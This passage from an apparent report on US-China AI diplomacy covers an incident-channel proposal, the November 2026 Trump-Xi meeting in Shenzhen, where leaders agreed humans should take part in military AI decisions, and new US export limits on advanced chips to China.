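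The incident channel resembles the hotline in Miotti's treaty, one of the least demanding parts of that draft. It does not require either government to reveal its methods or give up any chips.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader understanding on AI safety. But according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump also spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

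American policy on chips is moving away from an equal cap. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The dispute over chips and export controls remained open after the summit (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
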